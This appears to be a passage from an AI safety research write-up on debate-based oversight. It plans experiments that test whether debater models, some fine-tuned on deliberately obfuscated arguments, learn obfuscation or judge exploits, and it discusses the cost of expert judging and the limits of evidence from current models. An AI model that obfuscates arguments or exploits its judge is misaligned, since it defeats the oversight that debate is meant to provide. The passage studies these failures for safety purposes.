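The results could be mixed. If judge exploits spread in the ordinary runs while obfuscation died out in the seeded ones, that would suggest that judge exploits are the main danger on these questions. The experimenters should also search the critic's attacks on correct answers for obfuscation, because a critic that has to attack every answer has a stronger incentive to obfuscate than a proposer that can choose to defend a correct one.

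The experiment depends on fine-tuning the models on arguments that really are obfuscated, so before training, the experimenters would have to confirm that the search fails on most of them. If they couldn't write enough arguments on which the search fails, they would have learned that such arguments are hard to construct, at least about these puzzles. They would also need several runs of each kind, since the models trained on chest puzzles sometimes discovered a rare tactic in one run and missed it in another.

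Expert time could cost more than computation. One 100-step run with the Qwen debaters cost about $250, although a longer run with a more capable model would cost far more. If two physicists each spent four hours on every argument, 30 arguments would take 240 hours.

If an experiment found no obfuscation, the result would apply only to the models and questions tested. UK AISI wants theoretical guarantees partly because it thinks evidence from current models alone may be too weak to establish that later models are safe.
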